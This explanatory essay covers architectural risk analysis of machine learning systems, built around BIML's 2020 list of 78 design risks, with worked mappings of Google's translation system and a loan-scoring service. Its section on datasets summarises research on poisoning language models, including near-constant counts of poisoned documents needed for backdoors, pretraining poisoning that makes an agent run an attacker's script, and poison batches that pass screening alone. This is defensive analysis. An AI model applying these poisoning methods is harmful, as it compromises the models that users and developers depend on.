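# Architectural risk analysis of machine learning systems around 2020

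## Software security and the idea of analysing a design

Architectural risk analysis (ARA) is a review of a system's design, component by component and as a whole, to find and rank what could go wrong before anyone builds or deploys it. The practice comes from software security, the part of computer security that deals with how people build programs. In January 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia, applied it to machine learning. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) lists 78 risks in the nine components of a generic system and in the system as a whole. Other groups were compiling whole-system lists around the same time, but this one is the fullest. It also reflects the background of its first author, Gary McGraw, who had spent two decades on the security of ordinary software.

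### Some terms

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, engineers collect a large set of emails, label each one as spam or not, clean up the text and divide the result into datasets. During training, a learning algorithm works through one of these datasets and adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs mostly match the labels. During evaluation, the engineers test the model on messages they held back, to check that it has learned something general and hasn't just memorised its examples. The filter then goes into use on unlabelled mail. An offline system stops learning at this point, while an online system keeps learning during use, so a spammer can gradually train it to make mistakes.

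A risk, as BIML uses the word, is anything in the design that could lead to harm or compromise, with or without an attacker. If the filter's makers trained it only on English mail, that is a risk for an office in Lisbon even if no spammer ever notices. An attack is somebody's deliberate attempt to exploit the system. McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls turned into a bigot by feeding it bad data. A control is a measure that reduces a risk, such as limiting who can write to the store of training data. (That one is hardly feasible, as the BIML authors admit, when the data come from public sources.)

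Software defects include bugs, which are mistakes in the code, and flaws, which are mistakes in the design. The classic bug is the buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and an attacker uses the excess to take control. A flaw can make software insecure even if programmers implement the design perfectly. McGraw (2006), in *Architectural Risk Analysis*, the fifth chapter of his book *Software Security*, retells an example from the Diebold electronic voting machine, which Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University and his students had examined. The machine's designers had trusted the smart card that each voter brought to the booth. After a vote, the terminal sent the card a command that cancelled it, so anyone who had programmed a card to ignore the command could go on voting.

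### From penetrate and patch to design review

In the 1990s, companies mostly looked for security holes after release. A firm would have a "tiger team" try to break into the finished system, usually at the network level, and then patch the specific hole the team had used. McGraw (1997), in *Testing for security during development*, wanted to abandon this "penetrate and patch" routine and borrow the analysis techniques that engineers already used in software safety. A successful break-in reveals one way in, and patching it leaves any others undiscovered. A failed attempt may only mean that the team lacked imagination. Cigital's *Software Security*, an article from the consultancy where McGraw worked, treats penetrate and patch as typical of reactive security, which deals with known problems after the fact.

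McGraw came to software security through work on finding bugs. In a 2024 interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, he said that in 1995 he was working on a grant from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to find buffer overflows automatically. He then studied the security of the Java language and wondered why such good engineers had got so much of it wrong. He concluded that there was nowhere to learn how to get it right. In 2001 he and John Viega published *Building Secure Software*, one of the first books on the subject.

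Scanning tools got steadily better at finding bugs, but finding flaws still took a human expert, and McGraw thought the field was neglecting them. After chairing a workshop in 2003, he began using "bug" and "flaw" as technical terms. Peterson (2006), in *Bugs and flaws*, quotes a message in which McGraw explained that he wanted to focus attention on architecture. Some people on the Secure Coding mailing list, where this discussion took place, disliked the vocabulary. In the same thread, Wall (2006) quotes the security researcher Crispin Cowan, who held that the two words are exact synonyms and that the real contrast is between design and implementation. Cowan was probably right about English usage. McGraw agreed that the two terms mark the ends of a range with no sharp dividing line. Still, bugs and flaws differ in practice, as Peterson noted, because a programmer can fix a bug on the spot,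 while a flaw may need a remedy at some other level of the system.

### Are half of all security defects design flaws?

McGraw opens his 2006 chapter by stating that design flaws account for 50% of security problems, and SecurityWeek, a trade news site, quoted him giving the same figure in 2014. The chapter cites no study for the figure, which rested on the experience of people who reviewed software for a living. Michael Howard of Microsoft had told McGraw that more than half of the problems the company found in its security drive were architectural. In Cigital's own data, flaws made up 60% of the problems, though Cigital specialised in looking for flaws.

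The one outside count from the period is a 2002 study, cited by Wysopal (2004) on the Secure Coding list, in which the security firm @stake assessed 45 "e-business" applications for its clients and classed 70% of the defects as design flaws. This is better than anecdote, but the sample consists of one consultancy's customers, most of them running web applications. The figure also depends on what @stake meant by design. Fisher (2002), reporting the results in *Programs Design Is No. 1 Cause for Flaws*, quoted the firm's chief technology officer, Dan Geer, who called design flaws pervasive and gave buffer overflows as an example, though they are a standard example of a bug. Geer reasoned that a developer ought to anticipate hostile input, so failing to do so is a failure of design.

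Input checking shows how much the split between bugs and flaws depends on how defects are classified. @stake found it poor in 71% of the applications. McGraw's lecture slides, *How to avoid the top ten software security flaws*, list untrusted input under implementation bugs. Yet McGraw also contributed to *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), written for the IEEE Computer Society, which includes the lack of a consistent approach to validating data in its list of design flaws. Both classifications can be correct, because one forgotten check is a bug, while a system in which nobody decided where the checking should happen has a flaw. But two careful people could still classify the same defects and arrive at very different percentages.

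The evidence on the other side has the same weakness. In *The most frequent programming mistakes that cause software vulnerabilities*, Barbosa, Cerveira and colleagues (2019) examined 147 publicly reported vulnerabilities in Linux, Xen and OpenSSH and found that simple mistakes, such as a missing "if", were by far the most frequent. McGraw had already answered this kind of study in a 2009 message, which a subscriber signing as kowsik (2009) reproduces. He distinguished public vulnerability data, which mostly record what outsiders have noticed, from the defects that a company finds in-house. The distinction seems fair, and it means that a count of one kind can't settle the matter for the other.

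"Half" is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and the true share presumably varies a good deal with the kind of software and with who is counting. ARA depends on design flaws being common and hard to find by other means, but not on their exact share. McGraw insists that "you can't find design defects by staring at code." But his own chapter contains an exception, since Rubin's team described their work on the voting machine as an analysis of its source code. However, they set out an overview of the whole system before presenting their findings, and McGraw's method also starts with an overview.

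### How the analysis works

The first step is to draw the system on one page, with a box for every component and arrows for the connections between them. This can be surprisingly hard. McGraw recalls reviewing an online day-trading application with live links to the cash-machine network and the stock exchange. It had no design specification, and only one person in a company of a hundred knew how all of it worked. The team spent most of the first week interviewing that person. McGraw remarks that this person was also the biggest risk, because losing them in an accident would have stopped the business.

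Even a crude diagram can expose a security problem. McGraw gives the example of a web application with four tiers: the customer's computer, a web server, an application server and a database. Encryption protects the customer's password only as far as the web server. The diagram shows that the password then travels unprotected between machines, where an intruder may be able to listen in. The designers could add a second encrypted tunnel or encrypt the message itself. To see that either is needed, somebody has to mark the trust boundaries, the lines across which the system must check data or requests because the two sides deserve different degrees of trust.

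The analysts use the page for three kinds of analysis. In the first, *attack resistance analysis*, they check the design against known attacks. A common checklist is Microsoft's STRIDE, whose letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analysts decide which categories apply and whether the attacks would succeed. This finds flaws such as login tokens that an outsider can guess. McGraw rates the step as very good at finding known problems and poor at finding new ones.

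*Ambiguity analysis* is meant to find new risks. At least two people study the system separately and then compare their accounts of how it works. McGraw's team came upon the idea by chance in 1998 while reviewing an early version of Java Card, a system for running small programs on smart cards, for Visa. None of the standard attacks seemed to apply, but that was not enough to declare the product secure. The team members began explaining to one another how the system worked, rather than how it might fail, and found that they disagreed. Those disagreements led them to security problems. McGraw credits the technique with finding a flaw in how programs shared functions. Program A could lend a function to program B, which could then publish it to everybody without A's agreement.

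In the third activity, *weakness analysis*, analysts examine what the system depends on, including outside libraries, frameworks, the network, the hardware and the compiler that turns source code into a running program. They write down what the design assumes about each and ask what would happen if those assumptions were false. For example, researchers found that Java's standard mechanism for calling code on another machine failed "open", letting requests through when it should have refused them, which exposed every system that relied on it to the same kind of attack. Engineers who build on someone else's pre-trained model are exposed to its flaws in much the same way.

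The analysts then rank what they have found. McGraw defines risk here as probability times impact, a narrower definition than BIML later adopted. In his example, unauthorised share trades cost $150 each to reverse and happen 100 times a year, for an expected annual loss of $15,000, which a trading company might reasonably ignore. He generally distrusts such figures and prefers to sort risks into high, medium and low. BIML could not have used the formula directly, because a generic system has no owner and so no business impact to multiply by.

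McGraw acknowledged that in 2006 experts mostly did this work ad hoc, and that the results depended so heavily on who took part that one team's findings were hard to compare with another's. He thought ambiguity analysis was best taught by apprenticeship, and that novices should not do ARA at all. He also warned that "even the most secure components can be assembled into an insecure mess", and that nobody had solved the problem of putting the parts back together. Any method that analyses a system component by component has to address this problem.

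### Machine learning in 2019

BIML began as a retirement project. McGraw had published on neural networks as early as 1989 and had earned his doctorate under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter before going into security. He told Farrow that after Cigital was sold in 2016 and he retired, he wanted to know what had changed in machine learning over thirty years, and started reading current papers with a few others. They concluded that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security and that somebody should write something down. His co-authors were Harold Figueroa and Victor Shepardson of the technology company Ntrepid, and Richie Bonett of the College of William & Mary.

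Their article of August 2019 set out a programme with three strands: a taxonomy of known attacks, a hypothesis about representation, and an ARA of machine learning systems in general. They said people sometimes call an ARA a threat model, a usage for which McGraw had criticised Microsoft in 2006. They did not object to existing research, but thought most of it either studied particular attacks on running systems or dealt with protecting a system already built. They put Nicolas Papernot's application of classic security principles to machine learning in the second group. They wanted to know how to secure such systems "proactively while we are designing and building them".

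The article's hypothesis about representation, meaning the way a system encodes its inputs and what it has learned, is its best example of what a design view could add. Engineers normally evaluate a model on held-back data from the same source as the training data. A good score doesn't guarantee good performance on inputs from other sources, which an attacker is free to use. Many attacks that seem unrelated exploit this gap, including the faint noise that makes a classifier mistake a turtle for a rifle. The article suggests addressing the gap in the design, by measuring how typical each input is of the training data or by removing irrelevant variation before the input reaches the model. It reports no experiments showing that these remedies work.

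The comparison with the 1990s came a few months later, in the 2020 BIML report. Twenty-five years earlier, McGraw and colleagues wrote, hackers exposed one bug after another, the press covered each exploit breathlessly, and hardly anyone worked on the underlying engineering because fixing individual bugs felt like progress. They saw the same cycle starting again with attacks on machine learning. The comparison is persuasive as a description of what researchers and journalists were paying attention to, but weaker as a claim about danger. The hackers of the 1990s were breaking into everyday systems, whereas McGraw and colleagues call the attacks on machine learning "theoretical", with Tay as one of the few public exceptions, although a design review is supposed to come before the damage.

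They say they did the analysis mostly to organise their own thinking, and hoped that machine learning engineers and security staff would use it as a baseline for examining particular systems. They also included a wider range of risks than security people usually do. They argue that security is an emergent property of a whole system and that a fragile or unreliable system cannot be secure, so sloppy engineering belongs on the list as well as sabotage. The same four people have therefore produced two lists for machine learning, one of attacks and one of design risks. The second is much longer and took more work. What does it show that a list of attacks does not?

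## The nine-component model and how the risks were counted

The list of design risks begins with a one-page diagram of a generic system, as McGraw's method prescribes. McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that every machine learning design deserves its own analysis, and they offer theirs as a head start. They expected the risks they found to apply "almost certainly" to any specific system, which is a little too strong. The list includes attackers blinding a system's sensors and retraining it through its inputs, but a text translation program has no sensors, and an attacker can't retrain an offline system that way. The list works better as a set of questions, some of which an engineer can quickly rule out.

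### The nine components

Four of the nine components are processes: dataset assembly, the learning algorithm, evaluation and the inference algorithm. The other five are single things or collections: raw data in the world, datasets, inputs, the model and outputs. Arrows between the components represent the flow of information.

Raw data are unprepared material such as web pages, photographs or sensor readings. Dataset assembly turns this material into a form the learning algorithm can use, and engineers then divide it into three datasets. The learning algorithm trains the model on the training set. Engineers use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't change, and to check for overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples. They save the test set for evaluation after training. Once the model is in use, the inference algorithm applies it to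 new inputs to compute outputs.

Most of the boxes in this model stand for data or for something that people do to data, whereas those in McGraw's earlier example of a web application stood for machines. Data matters this much in machine learning because anyone who can alter the training set can alter what the finished program does. McGraw and colleagues consider data the most important thing to examine when securing such a system, ahead of the learning algorithm.

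The layout suits offline systems best. In an online system, inputs may become training data within hours, so the boxes for inputs and datasets overlap. The authors acknowledge this but did not draw a second diagram for online systems.

### The example of Google's translation system

McGraw and colleagues use Google's Neural Machine Translation system, which Google Translate adopted in 2016, to show how a real design fits the nine components. They call the mapping straightforward, but a comparison with the paper by Google's engineers suggests that it takes more care.

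For raw data, BIML lists internal Google datasets of unclear origin and adds that Google mentions Wikipedia and news sites. But in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) name those sites as the source of the 500 sentences per language pair on which human raters judged the translations. They don't say where the production training text came from, only that it was a hundred to a thousand times larger than the public collections, which held 36 million sentence pairs for English and French and 5 million for English and German. In a real analysis, this slip might lead a team worried about poisoned training data to check Wikipedia edits, when the open question is where the internal data came from.

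Dataset assembly consists of pairing sentences in two languages and splitting rarer words into "wordpieces". "Feud", for instance, becomes "fe" and "ud", while "makers" stays whole. A model does this splitting, and the engineers derived that model from training data. One of the nine components therefore contains a second, smaller learned system with its own raw data, which a thorough analyst would have to examine too.

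Under datasets, BIML lists a training set and a test set but omits the development set, also called a validation set, that Google's engineers used. This omission leads to a more serious mistake under evaluation, where BIML writes that training continues until the model produces consistent BLEU scores (a standard automatic measure of translation quality) on the test set. Wu and colleagues actually monitored the development set and used it to pick their best model before running the test. If they had tuned the model against the test set, its scores would no longer have measured performance on unseen text. Tuning on the test set also conflicts with BIML's own description of it as data for use after learning is complete.

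In the last stage of training, which was also optional, the engineers refined the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for translations that scored well. For English to French, this raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6. The engineers left this stage out of their experiments on production data.

BIML describes the learning algorithm as the structure of the network, which has an encoder that reads the source sentence, a decoder that writes the translation, and an attention module that lets the decoder focus on different parts of the source. It puts the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, which many engineers would call the learning algorithm, under evaluation. This is defensible, since people choose a network and a way of training it together. Still, two analysts could easily assign the same thing to different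 components, which would be useful in an ambiguity analysis because they would have to discuss it.

Inputs and outputs are simply sentences in the source and target languages, and the model consists of its hyperparameters and millions of learned parameters. For the inference algorithm, the BIML authors name the interface that everyone knows as Google Translate. But that is where users meet the system. The algorithm behind it is beam search, which builds a translation piece by piece and typically keeps 8 to 12 candidates in play. It ranks them with this formula:

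$$s(Y,X)=\frac{\log P(Y\mid X)}{lp(Y)}+cp(X;Y)$$

Here *X* is the source sentence, *Y* is a candidate translation and *P* is the probability that the model assigns to *Y*. The term *lp* corrects for length, because short candidates would otherwise tend to score higher, and *cp* penalises candidates that leave part of the source untranslated. Each correction has a setting that controls its strength. Wu and colleagues varied these settings without changing the model. On the English-to-French development set, the BLEU score was 31.4 with both settings at 0.2 and 27.2 with both at 1.0.

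So anyone who can change two numbers in the inference software can make the translations noticeably worse without modifying the model or the data. The BIML list includes tampering with inference settings, but an analyst whose mapping stops at the web interface has no reason to look for those settings.

### Labels and ranks

Each risk has a label of the form `[component:number:name]`, such as `[raw:1:data confidentiality]` or `[eval:1:overfitting]`. The authors use these labels to cross-reference risks and attach controls to them. If a control applies to a whole component, its label has "generic" in place of the number.

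Within each component, a risk's number is also its rank. McGraw and colleagues say they "identify and rank" these risks, but they give no scores or criteria and don't describe how they settled disagreements. The order is the judgement of four people who had read a lot of the research. They say only that they identify and discuss the system-wide risks, so those numbers may not be ranks.

An engineer can use this kind of ranking to decide where to look first within a component, but not to judge how much worse the first risk is than the second, or whether the third risk in one component is worse than the first in another. McGraw's 2006 chapter sorted risks into high, medium and low, which allows rough comparisons across a system. The nearest equivalent in the BIML report is its overall top ten, which draws on the first-ranked risk from every component and the last-ranked one for datasets. Without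 stated criteria, readers have little basis for disputing the order.

### Are there 78 risks or 79?

In slides for a February 2021 talk, McGraw and colleagues gave a risk count for each component. The table compares these counts with the number of labelled entries in the 2020 report.

| Part of the system | Kind | BIML's count | Printed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | collection | 13 | 13 |
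| Dataset assembly | process | 8 | 8 |
| Datasets | collection | 7 | 7 |
| Learning algorithm | process | 11 | 11 |
| Evaluation | process | 7 | 7 |
| Inputs | collection | 5 | 5 |
| Model | collection | 5 | 5 |
| Inference algorithm | process | 5 | 6 |
| Outputs | collection | 7 | 7 |
| System as a whole | | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **78** | **79** |

The extra entry is among the inference risks, where hyperparameters and confidence scores are both numbered 3, so the numbering stops at 5 although there are six risks. Presumably somebody added up the last number in each list. The mistake also appears in slides from July 2023, in which McGraw and colleagues give two examples of inference risks and promise three more, although the report has another four.

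A few cross-references are also off by one. For example, the control for dissimilar datasets points to `data:4`, but the risk is `data:3`. This could have happened if the authors added or moved entries late and didn't update every reference. The errors don't affect the analysis, and the name in each label usually makes the meaning clear, but anyone who tracks the risks by number alone will mix some of them up.

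Readers have also disagreed about what the 78 risks include. The abstract of *The Top 10 Risks of Machine Learning Security* (2020), a follow-up article in IEEE *Computer*, links all 78 to the nine components, as does Dark Reading's news report *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*. BIML itself counts 68 component risks and ten system-wide ones. A review in *Threat Model Thursday*, a series by the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack on the Shostack + Friends Blog, wrongly lists the ten system-wide risks as additional to the 78. The name "BIML-78", which BIML has since adopted, originated in that review.

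The number of risks listed for a component doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The three data components have 28 of the 78 risks, which fits the authors' emphasis on data. But the learning algorithm has 11, the second-longest list, even though they consider it far less of a security risk than the data. Inputs have only 5, although malicious input is among the most important categories of risk in computer security. The authors note that many of the risks to raw data and dataset assembly apply almost directly to inputs, but they don't list them again. They do list insecure storage twice, once for raw data and once for datasets. The total therefore depends a good deal on where they split or repeated an entry.

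### What the model leaves out

The diagram shows data flows as arrows, but the authors attached their risks to the boxes and, as Shostack + Friends Blog noted, did not apply the analysis to the flows. This gap matters because the flaw in McGraw's web application, the unprotected password, was on an arrow. A reviewer who worked through the nine components one at a time could miss a similar flaw in a machine learning system, such as a training set that somebody copies over an insecure connection to a rented server. The list partly covers data flows. One system-wide risk is tampering with data on the way between distributed components, and the first output risk is an attacker who gets between the system and whoever receives its results.

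The authors also set aside most attacks on infrastructure, as they say when they map known attacks onto the diagram. BIML's results page gives software frameworks and hardware accelerators as examples of what its attack taxonomy excludes. The risk list does have an entry for hosting, in which the authors advise engineers to protect their servers against "the usual pile of computer security stuff". But none of the nine boxes has an obvious place for the specialised chips that ran Google's translation service and did much of its arithmetic at reduced precision.

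This is reasonable because other guidance already covers servers and libraries, and a generic system has no particular framework to examine. However, weakness analysis is about these dependencies, so an engineer who wants a complete ARA has to add it.

The analysis covers the security of machine learning and leaves out its use as a security tool, for example to detect intruders. It is meant mainly to find problems. McGraw told Dark Reading that identifying the risks is "more than half the battle", since designers can then work around them.

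### Mapping a loan-scoring service

Suppose that a small lender wants a service that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The engineer in charge might fill in the nine boxes like this:

- **Raw data:** ten years of the lender's own loan records, plus reports from a credit bureau.
- **Dataset assembly:** a script that joins the two sources, fills in missing incomes and marks each loan as repaid or defaulted.
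- **Datasets:** the older loans for training, a later year for validation and the most recent completed year for testing.
- **Learning algorithm:** a standard method that combines many small decision trees.
- **Evaluation:** a comparison of predicted and actual defaults in the test year.
- **Inputs:** a new application form and a fresh bureau report.
- **Model:** the file that holds the trained trees.
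- **Inference algorithm:** the program that calculates a probability of default and compares it with a cut-off.
- **Outputs:** a score and a recommendation, which go to a loan officer.

Some problems appear as soon as the engineer writes this down. The lender knows what happened only to the people it lent to, so its records say nothing about how the applicants it turned down would have behaved. That falls under BIML's question of whether raw data represent the problem, and it needs no attacker. The script that fills in missing incomes also has to treat new applications in exactly the same way as old records. If the data team wrote one version and the web team another, the model will receive inputs unlike those it learned from. And applicants fill in the form themselves, with an obvious interest in the result. (McGraw and colleagues mention loan seekers as people who might manipulate a system's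 input.)

Other entries don't apply. The service has no sensors, and if the lender trained its model from scratch, the model can't have inherited a Trojan from a pre-trained one. Whether the online risks apply depends on how the lender updates the model, which the boxes don't show. If the lender retrains it every month on newly completed loans, the system is frozen between updates but still learns from the results of its own decisions.

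The engineer then has to add what the generic model leaves out, including the connection to the credit bureau, the library that builds the trees, the cloud servers, and the accounts of staff who can change the cut-off. The loan officer is also outside the nine components, although an officer who always follows the score is an example of overconfidence, one of the system-wide risks.

Finally, the engineer should re-rank the remaining risks. The lender can estimate how much a wrongly approved loan costs and how often one is likely to occur. BIML's order can be a starting point, but a risk near the bottom of its list may cost this lender the most.

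## Risks in raw data, dataset assembly and datasets

The first three components cover everything done to data before training, from collection to division into training, validation and test sets. Their 28 risks overlap a good deal. For example, McGraw and colleagues list poisoning under datasets but note that an attacker can poison data in any of the three components. The risks are therefore easier to follow when grouped by what goes wrong than by component. Two of them, manipulation of online systems and compromised base models, cause most of their harm later, during training and use.

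### Untrusted sources

An engineer who collects data from outside sources has to ask who could have altered it, and what would happen if a source changed or disappeared. Sensors can break, or an attacker can blind them. Adding more sensors sometimes helps, though McGraw and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm may treat their readings in surprising ways. Timing can also be a weakness. If a trading model relies on when prices arrive, anyone who can slow the network can change the model's inputs without altering the prices.

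The public web is especially hard to control. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the filters that remove junk and foreign-language pages. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13%, or roughly one in 750 attempts. This assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, which probably overstates their access. Still, 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the training collection whose filters they used.

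BIML also lists the filter as a risk, because an attacker who knows how it works can write material that passes. Graf and colleagues likewise assume that their attacker can run the publicly released filtering tools before posting anything. When they repeated the analysis for online advertisements, they found that this route would not work, because the main content of the ads never appeared in the extracted text.

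### Does the fraction matter, or the number?

McGraw and colleagues advise engineers to work out what share of the training data an attacker could control, and how fully. For some systems this is exactly the right question. Suppose that a program learns what normal web traffic looks like by averaging one measurement over 1,000 requests. The 990 genuine requests average 0, and an attacker adds 10 false ones, each 10 units away. The new mean is

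$$\frac{990\times 0+10\times 10}{1000}=0.1$$

The attacker controls 1% of the data and has shifted the mean by 0.1, which is 1% of 10. With 9,990 genuine requests, the same ten false points would have shifted it by only 0.01. The damage depends on the fraction of the data that is false and on how extreme each false point can be.

A real detector would reject points that are too extreme, so an attacker has to shift it gradually. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that accepts any point within a fixed radius of the current mean and then updates the mean. The attacker's best strategy is to place each false point just inside the edge of that radius. The mean moves towards the point, so the next one can be placed slightly further out. If the detector keeps only a fixed amount of data and the attacker supplies all the new points,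 the mean keeps moving until the detector accepts the real attack as normal.

If the attacker supplies only a fraction *ν* of the new points, the genuine ones pull the mean back. When the mean has moved by *D* radii, the average outward pull is *ν* and the average inward pull is (1 − *ν*)*D*. The two balance at

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

If the detector keeps accepting all the genuine traffic, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can therefore expect to shift the mean by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. BIML cites this paper in its attack taxonomy, and the advice about fractions is consistent with the paper's result.

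It doesn't fit backdoors in large neural networks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To test how much poisoned data a backdoor needs, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean ones. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and was meant to make the finished model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

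The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but that didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

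They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. It probably also helps the attacker that clean documents don't contain the trigger and so don't contradict the poisoned ones. In the averaging example, by contrast, every genuine request reduces the effect of the false ones.

An engineer who followed BIML's advice for the largest of these models would have calculated a tiny fraction and might well have stopped worrying. The number of documents is more informative. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, planting 250 documents would require comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. A small percentage of a large dataset can also be many items. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites research showing that somebody could poison 0.01%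 of the image collection LAION-400M, or 40,000 images, for about $60.

### How far the constant number holds

The 250-document threshold does not apply to every attack. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and didn't check whether they would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant hidden tool calls in an agent, a model that can operate other software. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the attack never worked with fewer than 750, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

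In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the text for a model's first stage of training, then turned the model into a command-line agent using clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model and an obscure string as the trigger, poisoning 0.1% of the text produced an agent that ran the script in at least one of 32 attempts on 20.0% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the share fell to 1.4%.

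So ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study had very little effect. But the documents were much shorter and contained only slightly more poisoned text in total. Hu and colleagues also kept the size of the collection fixed, so lowering the poisoned fraction also lowered the number of poisoned documents. Their result suggests that complicated behaviour takes more poison, but it doesn't show whether the fraction or the number was responsible.

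Adding clean data to poisoned data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues asked a model instructed to answer in German to write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

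Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. The name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training cannot separate them and tends to link the German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. People who screen data can therefore test a suspicious batch alone and find it harmless, even though it plants a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training set. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

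The fraction does matter to an attacker who simply wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison affects perplexity on clean text, where a higher perplexity means worse predictions. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *ε* is the poisoned fraction and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers that change with the size of the model and the length of training. The fractions in these experiments were larger than those in research on backdoors. A vandal therefore has a much harder job on a big dataset than somebody who wants to plant one specific behaviour.

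BIML's question was reasonable in 2020, when researchers usually described poisoning in percentages. Analysts now also need to ask how many examples one attacker could plant. The poisoned fraction is enough to judge the risk to a simple average, but a few hundred planted documents can be enough to compromise a large model that learns from public text.

### Encoding and false features

A dataset can be misleading even if no attacker has tampered with it, for example because information was lost during conversion. Converting Spanish text to plain ASCII drops the accents, so *papá* (dad) becomes *papa* (potato). Most image formats discard detail to save space. Normalisation, which puts data into a standard form, can remove the feature the model was supposed to learn, or make the task so easy that a good score means little.

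The sample may also be a poor match for the problem. McGraw and colleagues mention facial recognition systems that learned racial bias from badly designed datasets. They file this under "encoding integrity", which is confusing, because correctly encoded photographs can still show the wrong mix of people. They also describe a program, trained on English text with a little Spanish, that is meant to sort documents by topic but puts all the Spanish ones in one group. Counting the documents in each language would give some warning of this.

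Other data contain shortcuts, which can lie in the metadata (data about data, such as the camera settings stored with a digital photograph). In BIML's example, the training pictures of dogs are high-resolution stock photographs and those of cats are mostly Facebook memes. A model can then separate the two by resolution instead of by the animals shown.

The best-known case of a shortcut is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by detecting snow. McGraw and colleagues cite it as a demonstration of false features but don't mention that its makers deliberately trained it to be flawed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes how they chose 20 training images in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, to test whether people would notice the problem. They showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course.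 Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of each image had driven the prediction, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

The experiment shows how easily trained people miss a shortcut, but not how often shortcuts arise by accident. Another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* is better evidence for that. The researchers trained a classifier on an existing collection of newsgroup posts to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-back posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would score 50%. The classifier had relied on metadata, including message headers and authors' names. After the researchers removed many of these features, a new version scored higher on the web pages (69.0%) but lower on the held-back posts (88.6%), so a team that went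 by the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier.

### Entangled data

BIML's entry on data entanglement draws on *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), a paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They argue that machine learning is particularly prone to technical debt, the extra maintenance that programmers take on when they choose a quick solution over a clean one. In ordinary software, engineers can put a boundary around a part and change it without disturbing the rest. A trained model mixes all its inputs, so if one changes, the best weights for all the others may change too. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

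Suppose the credit bureau that supplies the loan-scoring service has always reported risk scores 20 points too high. The lender's model has learned from past loans what each reported score means in practice, so it correctly treats a 620 as mediocre and works well. Then the bureau corrects its mistake. Every applicant's score drops by 20 points, and the model starts to turn down people it would have accepted the day before, even though the new scores are more accurate. The lender has changed nothing and sees no error message.

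Sculley and colleagues describe this kind of failure in general terms, and they also describe a second kind. A company changes its product numbers but leaves the old ones in the database for a while, and its model keeps using both. A year later, in what looks like routine tidying, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions for older products become far less accurate.

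Both failures are hard to foresee because the people who make the change may not know that the model exists. Programmers have tools that trace which parts of a program depend on which others, but Sculley and colleagues found that similar tools for data were far less common. One remedy is to give the model a frozen copy of the outside data and update that copy only after checking, though the model then works with older information. Ozkaya (2021), of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US Defense Department, drew design advice from the CACE principle. *Overcoming Software Architecture Challenges for ML-Enabled Systems* recommends that architects separate routine changes from changes to tightly connected data, because the latter often spread unpredictably.

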